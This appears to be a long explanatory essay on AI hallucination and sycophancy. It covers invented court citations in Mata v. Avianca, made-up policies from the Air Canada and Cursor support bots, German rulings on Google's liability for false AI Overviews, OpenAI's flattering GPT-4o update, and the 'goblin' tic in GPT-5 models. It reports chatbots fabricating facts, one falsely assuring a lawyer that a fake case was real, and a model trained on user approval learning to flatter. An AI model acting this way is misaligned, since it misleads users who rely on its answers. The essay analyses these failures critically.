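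This method need not reduce the number of correct answers. In a sample of up to five checked claims per reply, GPT-5.2 made about 680 supported claims without reasoning and about 1,100 at high effort. Opus went from about 640 supported claims at low effort to about 800 at high effort, but its unsupported claims also rose, from about 550 to 650. Longer reasoning led to longer replies with more references, which gave Opus more chances to be wrong.

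Results on AA-Omniscience are just as mixed. Fable's accuracy rose from 77% at high effort to 79% at max, and its wrong answers fell from 13% to 12% of questions. But Gemini 4 Carbon's hallucination rate rose from 4% at medium effort to 11% at high. One possible reason is that longer reasoning can lead a model to give a plausible answer when it would otherwise have abstained. Other researchers have found that reasoning makes models abstain less, while Fan and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 abstained considerably more when it reasoned. Developers have to test the effect of reasoning for each model and effort setting.

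### Checking a draft

Finally, a system can write an answer, check each claim in it and remove any that fail. Dhuliawala and colleagues at Meta tested this in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023). The model drafted a short biography, wrote questions to test its claims, answered them without looking at the draft, and then revised the draft. The share of correct facts rose from 56% to 71%, while the average number of facts per biography fell from 16.6 to 12.3. That means each biography lost, on average, about half a correct fact and nearly four wrong ones. The model was an early one that made many mistakes, so there were many to remove.

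A model that checks itself from memory can repeat its error, especially if it learned the same falsehood from many sources, so looking things up is safer. The checking program in *HalluHard* was built to measure errors, not correct them, but it gives an idea of the work involved. For each claim, it runs up to five rounds of searches, opens a few of the pages or PDFs, selects the relevant passages and decides whether they support the claim. The searches for ten replies, with roughly 120 claims, cost about $0.11, not counting the language model that judged the evidence. The whole process cost about a third as much as using OpenAI's web-search agent instead.

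The program agreed with human annotators 88% of the time about whether a source supported a claim. If it were equally reliable for true and false claims, and a draft contained 70 true and 30 false ones, the program would remove about 26 false claims and 8 true ones. Some of those 8 might be disputable, since the two annotators agreed only 92.5% of the time. The annotators also needed around ten hours to check ten replies, which is why developers would want to automate the work.

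## Invented court citations and company policies

Chatbots have invented court cases that lawyers then cited in filings, and company policies that customers then relied on to make decisions. These lawyers and customers did not check the chatbots' answers, sometimes because they had no reason to doubt them.

### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca because a metal serving cart struck his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the claim because he had missed the two-year deadline in the Montreal Convention, the treaty that governs injuries on international flights. His lawyers answered that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the deadline.

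The sanctions order in *Mata v. Avianca, Inc.* (Southern District of New York, 2023) explains how the plaintiff's lawyers came to cite invented cases. Steven Schwartz, who did the research, had always practised in state courts, and his firm's legal database had limited access to federal cases. He turned to ChatGPT, which he had never used and took for a kind of "super search engine". He first asked it to argue that Avianca's bankruptcy had paused the deadline for suing, and it did so without citing any cases. When he typed requests such as "provide case law" and "show me more cases", it described decisions that did not exist. Peter LoDuca, a colleague who was admitted to practise in that court, signed the filing on 1 March 2023 without reading any of the cases.

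One of the six invented decisions was *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*. It had a citation in the proper form, the names of real appeal judges and a docket number from a different case. Avianca's lawyers told the court they could not find most of the cases, and Judge P. Kevin Castel ordered copies. Schwartz put together excerpts written by ChatGPT, and LoDuca submitted them under oath. Castel called the legal analysis in the *Varghese* excerpt "gibberish", and the excerpt began as a claim over the death of George Varghese but turned into Anish Varghese's complaint about an overbooked flight.

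Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case, and it replied that the case "does indeed exist" and was available on the legal databases Westlaw and LexisNexis. His first affidavit implied that this answer had reassured him before one of the filings. He later said that he had asked only after Castel threatened sanctions in May, when he already suspected the case was fake. Castel treated the conflicting accounts as evidence of bad faith. Asking ChatGPT was a poor check at either time, because the same model had invented the case.

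Castel ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000 between them and to send letters to Mata and to each judge falsely named as an author of the fake opinions. He wrote that there was nothing inherently improper about using a reliable AI tool, and that the record would "look quite different" if the lawyers had admitted the problem soon after Avianca raised it. Invented cases can also be hard to get rid of. The lawyers' counsel accidentally listed three of the fake cases as authorities in the first version of their defense brief.

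### Air Canada and Cursor

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the site's chatbot wrote that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought the tickets and applied within a week. Air Canada refused to pay, although one of its representatives admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

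Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case for the British Columbia tribunal, said this in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

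Air Canada also pointed out that the linked page had the correct rule. Rivers answered that the airline had not explained why customers should check one part of its website against another. A defence based on the airline's contract terms failed because it never submitted the terms. He ordered it to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, made up of $650.88 in damages plus interest and fees. (The decision contains two addition errors of $10 each, both in the airline's favour, so the damages should have been $670.88.)

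Moffatt v. Air Canada may not be a case of AI hallucination, though it often appears in lists of them. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, and Moffatt used it before ChatGPT's release, so an employee rather than a language model could have written the wrong sentence.

In April 2025, some users of Cursor, an AI-assisted program for writing code, found that logging in on one computer logged them out on another. One of them emailed the company and got a reply from "Sam", who said a subscription covered only one device. Sam was a bot, and Cursor had no such policy. Programmers who work on several machines complained on Reddit and Hacker News, and some cancelled their subscriptions. Michael Truell, one of the company's founders, apologised and wrote that Cursor was investigating whether a recent security change had caused the logouts. The company then began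 to label AI-written support emails.

### Why these answers are easy to invent

A US case citation lists, in a fixed form, the names of the parties, a volume number, an abbreviation for the series of law reports, a page number, a court and a year. A model learns this form well, but no rule connects the names to the numbers. This is the rare-facts problem that Kalai and colleagues analysed, except that here the right answer may be that no such case exists.

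Company policies vary more in form than court citations, but they also follow common patterns. Many companies set a period for refund claims, and many software subscriptions limit the number of devices. If the model's input doesn't include the company's actual rule, the model is likely to produce a typical one. Cursor's bot had an especially hard question to answer because it concerned a software fault, which the company's policies could not explain.

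The wording of a request can make invention more likely. "Show me more cases" implies that more exist, and a customer who asks why a program keeps logging them out expects a reason.

A lawyer can look up a citation in an independent record within minutes, but a customer usually has only the company's word for its policy, and the chatbot appears to speak for the company. This is a good reason to hold companies to a high standard for their support bots, even if each error costs little.

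### What the court database counts

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, began collecting court decisions about hallucinated material in April 2025. His database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, includes decisions in which the court discussed the use of AI more than in passing and found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated content. An opponent's accusation alone is normally not enough, but Charlotin makes an exception for some decisions in which the use of AI was alleged but not confirmed. The database does not cover every fake citation, so it cannot show what share of AI-assisted filings contain one.

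It grew quickly from the 129 cases in The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content*:

| Date | Cases in the database |
|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | 129 |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 |
| 23 November 2026 | 2,334 |

The October figure comes from Vaquill, a company that sells legal data and analysed a download of the database. Of 1,492 American entries, 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. Entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to October. In Britain, the barrister Matthew Lee keeps a separate list, which had reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases by late October (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

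The number of cases may now be falling. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026), the source of the latest total, reports 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools, and does not think there are that many cases, "all things considered".

Part of the decline is probably due to a delay in finding cases. The database gained 150 entries between 10 October and 23 November, but only 117 cases belong to the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the new entries were from earlier quarters. The difference of 86 cases between the first and third quarters could therefore shrink a good deal. But the database is also growing more slowly, which suggests that some of the decline is real. It gained about 3.4 entries a day in those six weeks, compared with 5 a day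 over the preceding five months.

### Better models and more court cases

Researchers at Stanford reported in 2026 that the newest models rarely invent references, while sycophancy has grown. About 60% of the cases in Charlotin's database date from 2026. These findings are compatible because the database counts incidents, while the researchers described model behavior.

Chatbot use may have grown faster than accuracy improved. If models invented citations a fifth as often, but ten times as many people asked them for cases, courts would receive twice as many fake citations.

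The people in the database may not have used the newest models either. Vaquill found that 466 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers listed the tool as "implied" or "unidentified", so we can't tell from the database whether better models would have prevented most of them. Some people may not have meant to use a chatbot at all. In November 2026 the *Guardian* reported that a senior Crown prosecutor in England had cited an imaginary case to the High Court. The newspaper understood that the case came from an AI answer generated during an internet search, according to an extract in guestposter's *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026).

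Court decisions also lag behind the filings they concern. Almost four months passed between the filing in Mata's case and the sanctions, and other disputes take longer, so a decision from early 2026 may concern a model from 2025. Lawyers and judges have also learned to look for invented cases, and Charlotin has automated some of the work of collecting them. Nobody has measured how much each factor contributes. The delay is a particularly good explanation because it would cause cases to start falling some time after the models improved, as they now seem to be doing.

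More sycophancy could change the kind of error that reaches a court. Schwartz began by asking for an argument on one side. Given the same request, a newer model with web search might find real cases and exaggerate how well they supported his client. In *HalluHard*, web search reduced invented references much more than it reduced claims that the cited source did not support. A lawyer may find unsupported claims harder to catch than invented cases, because the citations lead to real decisions.

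### Checks outside the model

A program can extract every citation from a draft, look it up in a legal database and compare the names of the parties. This check would have exposed the invented decisions in Mata's case, because the citations that Castel traced led to other cases. Charlotin has developed such a checker, called PelAIkan.

Looking up a citation doesn't establish what the decision says. The fake *Varghese* opinion also cited several real cases, with correct names and numbers, for points they did not support. To catch this, someone has to read the decision, or a second model has to compare it with the claim, and that model can also make mistakes. Retrieval alone has not solved the problem. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in legal research tools that use retrieval. Those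 tools have since been updated, but Vaquill recounts that in April 2026 a US appeals court dealt with errors in a filing by a lawyer who had used Westlaw's CoCounsel. UNC Law Library also mentions a new court rule that requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurately cited.

A company can restrict its customer support bot to approved text. The model identifies the customer's question, and the program displays the matching policy passage word for word. Air Canada's chatbot had already linked to the right page, so showing the relevant sentence would have given Moffatt the correct rule. A bot restricted this way can't answer questions that nobody anticipated, and it can still select the wrong passage.

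Such a bot therefore needs a way to hand the conversation to a person, for example when no approved passage fits, a customer disputes an answer, or money is at stake. Cursor's customer had a technical fault that no policy explained, and an employee could have investigated it. Handovers take staff time, which companies adopt support bots to save. The label Cursor added takes less staff time and warns customers to be careful, but it doesn't give them the actual policy.

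### Who is liable

Courts have mostly punished the people who filed invented citations. Among American cases involving lawyers, Vaquill calculated a median penalty of $3,000 and a maximum of about $110,000, counting fines and awards of legal fees. Several courts wrote that they would probably have been more lenient if the lawyers had been open about the error, which gives lawyers a reason to report mistakes early. In Moffatt's case, the tribunal held the company that used the chatbot responsible.

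In Germany, a regional court in Munich ruled on 28 May that Google, as the developer, was directly liable for false statements about two publishers in AI Overviews (LG München I, 2026). When someone searched for one publisher's name with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete suggested, the overview answered yes and described subscription traps and frequent name changes. It had confused the publishers with unrelated companies.

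Google argued that it was only displaying other people's information and that users could check the links. The court rejected this because the overview had its own wording and structure and, above all, contained claims that appeared in none of the linked pages. The first page the overview cited, a law firm's warning, did not mention the publishers. The court added that a person who makes a false statement is not normally excused just because others could disprove it through further research, and that overviews would be much less useful if people had to check every link.

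German law usually requires a search engine to act only after someone points out an obvious violation. The court refused to apply that limit to AI Overviews because Google could compare an overview with its sources without contacting the people who wrote them. It did not decide whether the duty to check begins only after a complaint, because the publishers had complained and Google had not made the comparison. The court also worried that victims would otherwise have nobody to sue, since the linked websites had never made the false claims.

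The ruling is an interim injunction that carries fines of up to €250,000 per violation but awards no damages. Google said it would appeal, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026). The comparison the court had in mind would catch claims that no source supports, but would miss false claims that the overview repeated accurately from a web page, such as the advice about eating rocks.

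Other German courts have not all agreed. Four days later, a Berlin court rejected trademark and unfair-competition claims over AI search summaries, reasoning that users understand them as drawn from other websites. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) describes a clear difference in approach between the two decisions, though they concerned different areas of law. Pfitzer's *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (2026) describes a later ruling by a third court, in Aachen, against Google over AI Mode, its conversational search. The answers attributed another professor's suspension and criminal conviction to a doctor. On the day he found out, he asked Google to delete them, and Google replied that it would take no action.

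## The flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made the chatbot flatter its users. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. Bing's chatbot had quarrelled with people who corrected it, which was obviously a fault. Flattery is harder to catch before a release because many people enjoy it.

### From Thursday to Tuesday

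OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Sam Altman, the chief executive, announced that the update had improved the model's intelligence and personality. The company expected users to find the change fairly subtle and gave little detail in its release notes.

Users began complaining right away. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential" (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, *The New York Times*, 2025). On Sunday Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot's personality "too sycophant-y and annoying" (quoted in *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users*, Live Science, 2025).

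Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt as a stopgap. *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (Willison, 2025) sets out the two versions, which a well-known jailbreaker had extracted. The old one included the instruction "Try to match the user's vibe". The new one told the model to be direct and to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI employee, at first blamed the old prompt for the problem. OpenAI later confirmed that the line about the user's vibe was not the cause, and other observers reported that it had been there for much longer.

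OpenAI started the rollback on Monday 28 April. It took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable while they switched models. On Tuesday the company confirmed that users were back on an earlier version.

### Approval as a reward

OpenAI wrote in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It published a much fuller account on 2 May. According to OpenAI, the update combined several changes, meant partly to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when tested alone. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

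A small example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose that during training someone asks whether to put their savings into the soggy cereal café, and the model writes one candid answer and one flattering answer. The primary signal gives the candid answer 0.8 and the flattering one 0.5. An approval signal, which estimates how much the user will like each answer, gives them 0.4 and 0.9. If the approval signal has a weight of w and the primary signal has the rest, the total rewards are:

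candid: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.4w = 0.8 − 0.4w

flattering: 0.5(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.5 + 0.4w

| Weight of approval | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.66 |

The flattering answer leads when w exceeds 0.375. Suppose that the thumbs signal has a weight of 0.2, and that a second change, also with a weight of 0.2, favours the flattering answer just as strongly. An engineer who tests either change alone will see the candid answer comfortably ahead. With both in place, approval has a weight of 0.4 and the flattering answer leads by 0.02. Even a lead this small can matter, because training acts on it over many prompts.

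Users' ratings probably favour flattery. In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) quotes the researcher John Schulman, who suspects that sycophancy arises when the same person writes the prompt and rates the reply. Someone who has just thought of opening a café is a worse judge of an answer that calls it a bad idea than a stranger who has no stake in the plan. Lambert also wonders who regularly clicks thumbs-up. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but a thumbs-up could mean many things, including that the user enjoyed the compliment.

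Lambert infers that OpenAI trained a separate model to predict users' ratings and that this proved too easy to exploit. He adds that reinforcement learning with several rewards will always climb the simplest one. "Always" is too strong, since in the café example the outcome depends on the weights. But a model can surely learn to praise people more easily than it can learn to judge cafés. (A reward can also teach something much more trivial, such as the verbal habit that later spread through OpenAI's GPT-5 models.)

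OpenAI had seen cases in which a user's stored memories made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that this was widespread. The effect would be hard to test before release, because every user's memories are different and a fixed set of test prompts normally includes none.

OpenAI's two explanations also do not quite match. The first describes thumbs ratings as a routine part of how the company trains its models, while the second presents them as an addition in this update. Willison (2025) was surprised that OpenAI, which had collected the ratings for years, seemed to be using them this way for the first time. It may have used them less directly before. OpenAI called its findings an early assessment, and its post contains no results from retraining the model without the ratings, which would show how much they contributed.

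### Good results and a bad feeling

The offline evaluations looked good, including those that tested behaviour, and the small number of users who tried the new model in the A/B test seemed to like it. None of the checks before release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's Model Spec discouraged it. OpenAI researchers were working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process. Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

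Even a bad test result might not have stopped the launch, because OpenAI had set no limit on how much the model could flatter well-meaning users. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with users who intended harm. OpenAI also had some tests for hallucination and deception, but used them more to track progress than to block a release.

The A/B test was a particularly weak check on this update because it measured user approval, which the training had already rewarded. A model that had learned to win approval by flattery would do well on it. The complaints after the release came partly from people who deliberately gave ChatGPT ridiculous ideas to see how it would respond, which few participants in an A/B test have any reason to do.

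Some of OpenAI's expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off, and OpenAI had to choose between their impression and the results of its automated and A/B tests. It released the model, and afterwards called this "the wrong call". Lambert has some sympathy for the people who made the decision, because they had perhaps hundreds of measurements to consider, models often feel odd, and it is hard to pin down why. Willison thought the company's biggest mistake was trusting the test results over the experts.

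Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a less forgiving account, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers made many candidate updates and A/B tested a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. The winner was known inside the company as HH. Model Behavior, the OpenAI team responsible for the chatbot's tone, then tried HH and found it too eager to keep conversations going and to validate the user in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

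OpenAI, by contrast, wrote in its post that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Both accounts could be accurate if the company counted only formal test reports and left out the Slack discussion. The difference still matters because a manager can do little with a report that a model feels slightly off. If the report is that the model flatters people, the manager can ask someone to write fifty prompts about terrible business ideas and read the answers that afternoon.

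The accounts also differ on what made HH attractive. OpenAI cited ratings, preferences and "usage patterns" in general terms, while four employees told the *Times* that people who had HH were more likely to come back to ChatGPT every day. By then, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, had come to treat the return rate as an important measure. Hannah Wong, a spokeswoman, said the company looks at whether users return because this shows that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. Often it does, but users may also return because they enjoy being flattered.

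Some respected people in the field suspected that OpenAI had made the model flattering on purpose. Lambert rejected this in May 2025, calling the episode a simple error in training and evaluation. He had talked to leading people who train models' behaviour at several companies, and they were not thinking about user retention. He may well be right about them, but a company also shapes its product by choosing among finished versions. If one of five versions flatters more than the rest, and flattery brings people back, a comparison of return rates will tend to favour that version even if nobody intended the flattery.

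The problem remained after the rollback. OpenAI restored GG, a version released in late March, and described its responses as more balanced. But Altman's complaint about "the last couple of" updates also covered GG. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept it for its gains in mathematics, science and coding. Altman and other leaders had also been warned about GG in March, when they received many emails from people who wrote that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe to them. GPT-4o remained the default model until August.

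### Crises, lawsuits and estimates

Hill and Valentino-DeVries identified almost 50 cases in which someone went through a mental health crisis while talking with ChatGPT. Three of these people died, and nine spent time in hospital. In some of the conversations they describe, sycophancy and falsehood are hard to separate. ChatGPT told a corporate recruiter in Toronto that he had invented a formula that would break the internet, and told an accountant in New York that he was living in a computer simulation.

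These crises happened while people were using ChatGPT, but the cases don't show how many of them ChatGPT caused, since a person who is becoming ill may also start talking to a chatbot for hours a day. HH can account for only a small part of the harm, because it was public for a few days and the cases stretch over months.

The best-known case began before HH was released to the public. Adam Raine, a teenager in California, started talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March 2025 and died in April. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the chatbot periodically suggested a crisis line but also discouraged him from telling his family what he intended. His parents sued OpenAI in August. The company then acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations.

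Many more lawsuits followed, and in February 2026 a San Francisco court coordinated twelve of them. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) summarises the suits as alleging that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave people information about self-harm. Tech Justice Law Project's *Case Update*, which presents the plaintiffs' side, describes the suits as arising from GPT-4o. Two of the first eight concern minors, according to the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026).

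By December there were 33 coordinated suits, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product, and so subject to the stricter standards of product liability law, or a service, as OpenAI argues. In one of the newest suits, the family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026, alleges that ChatGPT romanticised death in conversations about Stoic philosophy. OpenAI had already retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT when he first told it of suicidal thoughts in late March, so if the family is right, the danger was not limited to that model.

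State governments have also sued OpenAI, starting with Florida in June 2026 and followed by eight other states in October (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded safety claims. They also accuse it of releasing one model after another with too little safety testing, and present sycophancy as evidence that the company manipulates users to keep them engaged. The reporting on HH partly supports the manipulation claim, because return rates helped HH win, but it does not show that anyone at OpenAI wanted a model that flatters.

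The court decisions on these points have been procedural and do not settle whether ChatGPT was to blame for a death. The San Francisco order only brought similar suits together. In April 2026, federal judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause a suit over a man who killed his mother and then himself, because parallel state cases would not resolve all of its claims, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

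OpenAI has estimated how many users show signs of trouble. The shares below come from its *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), and the numbers of people are based on the 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had at the time.

| Possible sign in a given week | Share of users | People |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
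| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The groups overlap, so the numbers can't be added up. The estimates are also quite uncertain. If OpenAI's detection system wrongly flagged one unaffected user in 2,000 for psychosis or mania, those errors alone would amount to 0.05% of users, most of the figure in the table. OpenAI acknowledges this problem and expects its estimates to change.

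The table counts people who may be unwell for any reason, including some who would have been unwell without ChatGPT. The estimates also date from after GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, so they don't measure how many people the April update affected. Mental health professionals told the *Times* that OpenAI might be understating the risk, because studies suggest that 5% to 15% of the population may be prone to delusional thinking. That group is much larger, but it consists of people who might be vulnerable to constant validation, and most of them are not in a crisis.

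An earlier study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people for a month. On average, the people who used ChatGPT the most had the worst mental and social outcomes, though unhappy people may simply use it more. Either way, some of the users who do most to raise return rates are doing badly, so return rates are a doubtful measure of how much good a chatbot does.

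### GPT-5 and the opposite complaint

OpenAI trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, to be less sycophantic. It scored replies to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the new main model scored 0.052, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o (lower is better). In early A/B tests, sycophancy was 69% less common among free users and 75% less among paying users.

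These are large improvements, but OpenAI measured them with much the same kind of score that it had trained on. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the release, raises the worry that such training removes obvious flattery and leaves a subtler kind, which would be more dangerous because people would not notice it. The commentary also accepts that removing the obvious kind is a large improvement in the short term. In outside tests on a related problem, psychiatrists at Stanford, working with Common Sense Media, judged GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems and giving specific advice, but it could not pick up harmful patterns over a long conversation.

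Although GPT-5 flattered users less, its August version gave the desired kind of response in only 27% of OpenAI's own set of difficult mental health conversations. An update in October raised this to 92%, and raised the score for conversations about emotional reliance from 50% to 97%. OpenAI deliberately chose hard cases, so the low scores do not reflect ordinary use. Clinicians found that the October model gave 39% to 52% fewer undesired responses than GPT-4o, depending on the subject. The clinicians agreed with each other about what the chatbot should have written only 71% to 77% of the time.

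OpenAI cut off most people's access to GPT-4o on the day it introduced GPT-5. Many users complained that the new model was cold and wanted the old one back. Thousands protested under the hashtag #Keep4o, according to The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now significant social events*. OpenAI soon made GPT-4o available again to paying customers.

In mid-October Altman wrote that the company had managed to "mitigate the serious mental health issues", and that ChatGPT could be friendlier again. Users could now choose among personalities such as "candid", "quirky" and "friendly". The same month, Turley announced a "Code Orange" to all employees. Four people with access to OpenAI's Slack told the *Times* he wrote that the company faced the greatest competitive pressure it had ever seen and that the safer version was not connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of raising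 daily active users 5% by the end of the year.

A friendlier tone and a growing audience are legitimate aims, and a chatbot can be warm without agreeing to everything. But usage was one of the measures on which HH had done well, and six months later the company was again under pressure to increase usage.

OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o for good on 13 February. A newspaper feature excerpted by skybrian describes users who still preferred it and thought GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 lacked its emotion and understanding. Many of them belonged to r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a Reddit forum with 48,000 members.

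### When a persona disappears

Researchers had already seen this kind of attachment among users of Replika, an app that offers AI companions. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) found that active users felt closer to their companion than to their best human friend, and expected to mourn its loss more than the loss of any other technology.

Julian De Freitas, who teaches at Harvard Business School, has since compared that app with ChatGPT. Boles (2026), in *Chatbot attachment issues*, describes the study, which used 54,861 posts from Reddit forums about the two products. In February 2023 Replika abruptly removed erotic role-play after the Italian data protection authority raised concerns about minors. OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, and had advertised the new model in advance. The researchers compared posts from the 30 days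 before and after each change:

| Forum | Negative posts before | Negative posts after |
|---|---|---|
| Replika | 13% | 38% |
| ChatGPT | 20% | 33% |

Some of the increase on the ChatGPT forum may come from ordinary dissatisfaction with a new product. However, posts expressing sadness and anger over a loss also increased, and people wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". Among the posts about losing an attachment, about 20% on the Replika forum and 15% on the ChatGPT forum also mentioned mental health, with words such as "depressed" or "can't cope". Such words are not a diagnosis, and people who post on these forums are probably more devoted to their chatbots than most. De Freitas does not regard attachment to an AI as a problem in itself, since it can give people a sense of support, but he sees a danger in leaving them vulnerable to whatever the company does next.

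Some users try to protect themselves by writing instructions to preserve a companion's behaviour or move it to another company's AI. *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (2026) found this in interviews, a survey and more than 41,000 Reddit posts and comments. *“Death” of a Chatbot* (2026) argues that companies should design a chatbot's ending as carefully as the product, so that users get some closure, and notes that no platform has done so.

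A bad persona is much harder for a developer to remove once users have grown attached to it. OpenAI could withdraw HH after a few days with little protest because hardly anyone had had time to grow fond of it. When it withdrew GPT-4o after more than a year, some people lost what they regarded as a friend, and they were often attached to the same warmth and validation that OpenAI was trying to reduce.

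### Blocking a launch over behaviour

The most important promise in OpenAI's post of 2 May was to treat hallucination, deception, and problems with reliability or personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence is only rough measurements or experts' impressions and A/B tests look good. Under that rule, the Model Behavior team's objection to HH could have blocked its launch.

It is difficult to apply, though. If any vague unease can stop a release, few models will be released, but if an objection needs numbers behind it, experts' impressions will again fail to stop a release, as in April. A sensible compromise would be to delay a release just long enough to build a test for the problem the experts suspect. For HH, the testers would have needed a fixed standard for an acceptable answer, because GG was also too flattering and comparing the two would have made HH look only somewhat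 worse.

OpenAI also promised an optional "alpha" phase, in which interested users would try some models before release. This might well have exposed the problem with HH, since the company's most vocal users disliked it immediately. OpenAI's promise to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction is less reassuring, because someone who is satisfied with GPT-4o, talks to it every day for a year and grieves when it is withdrawn may still have been better off with a less agreeable chatbot.

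OpenAI has kept its promise to test more. It had a measure of sycophancy by August 2025, and in October it added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to the standard safety tests for future models. *GPT-5 sensitive conversations* describes the new test sets. OpenAI later tested GPT-5.3 Instant with long simulated conversations. But a test can block a launch only if someone is prepared to act on a bad result, and OpenAI's October post doesn't mention any release that the company held back because of the model's personality.

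The figures for GPT-5 are also more than a year old and describe a model that OpenAI has replaced several times, so they don't establish how sycophantic its current models are. The Stanford report of growing sycophancy in 2026 suggests that the problem persists. A low score for flattery is compatible with that report, because a model can stop praising ideas like a soggy cereal café and still accept a lawyer's weak argument too readily.

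## The spread of creature words through OpenAI's GPT-5 models

OpenAI blamed the flattering GPT-4o update partly on a reward based on user approval, but published no experiment that isolated the reward's effect. It had better evidence of the cause when its GPT-5 models began mentioning goblins, a mostly harmless habit that is much easier to count than flattery. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 2026) traced the habit to a reward for one optional setting in ChatGPT.

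### From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5

After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, and the company checked its replies for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked colleagues to include those words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

A rare word can rise that much without most users noticing. If "goblin" had appeared in one reply in 10,000, it would now appear in fewer than three in 10,000. OpenAI did not find the level especially alarming.

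GPT-5.4 followed in March 2026 and used the words even more. Some users complained that "goblin" turned up in "almost every conversation", according to Gizmodo, and OpenAI investigated again. GPT-5.5 had begun training before the company found the cause. When employees tested the new model in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, they immediately noticed how often it mentioned goblins. When Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, asked GPT-5.5 to draw a unicorn out of text characters, the result looked more like a goblin, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*.

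OpenAI contrasts this habit with faults that show up as a falling test score or a jump in a training measurement. OpenAI had no reason to test for the word "goblin", so the first clue came from someone who happened to notice it. A program could compare how often every word occurs in the replies of two versions, so nobody would have to guess which words to look for. It would also flag many harmless changes, which someone would have to sort through.

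### The Nerdy setting

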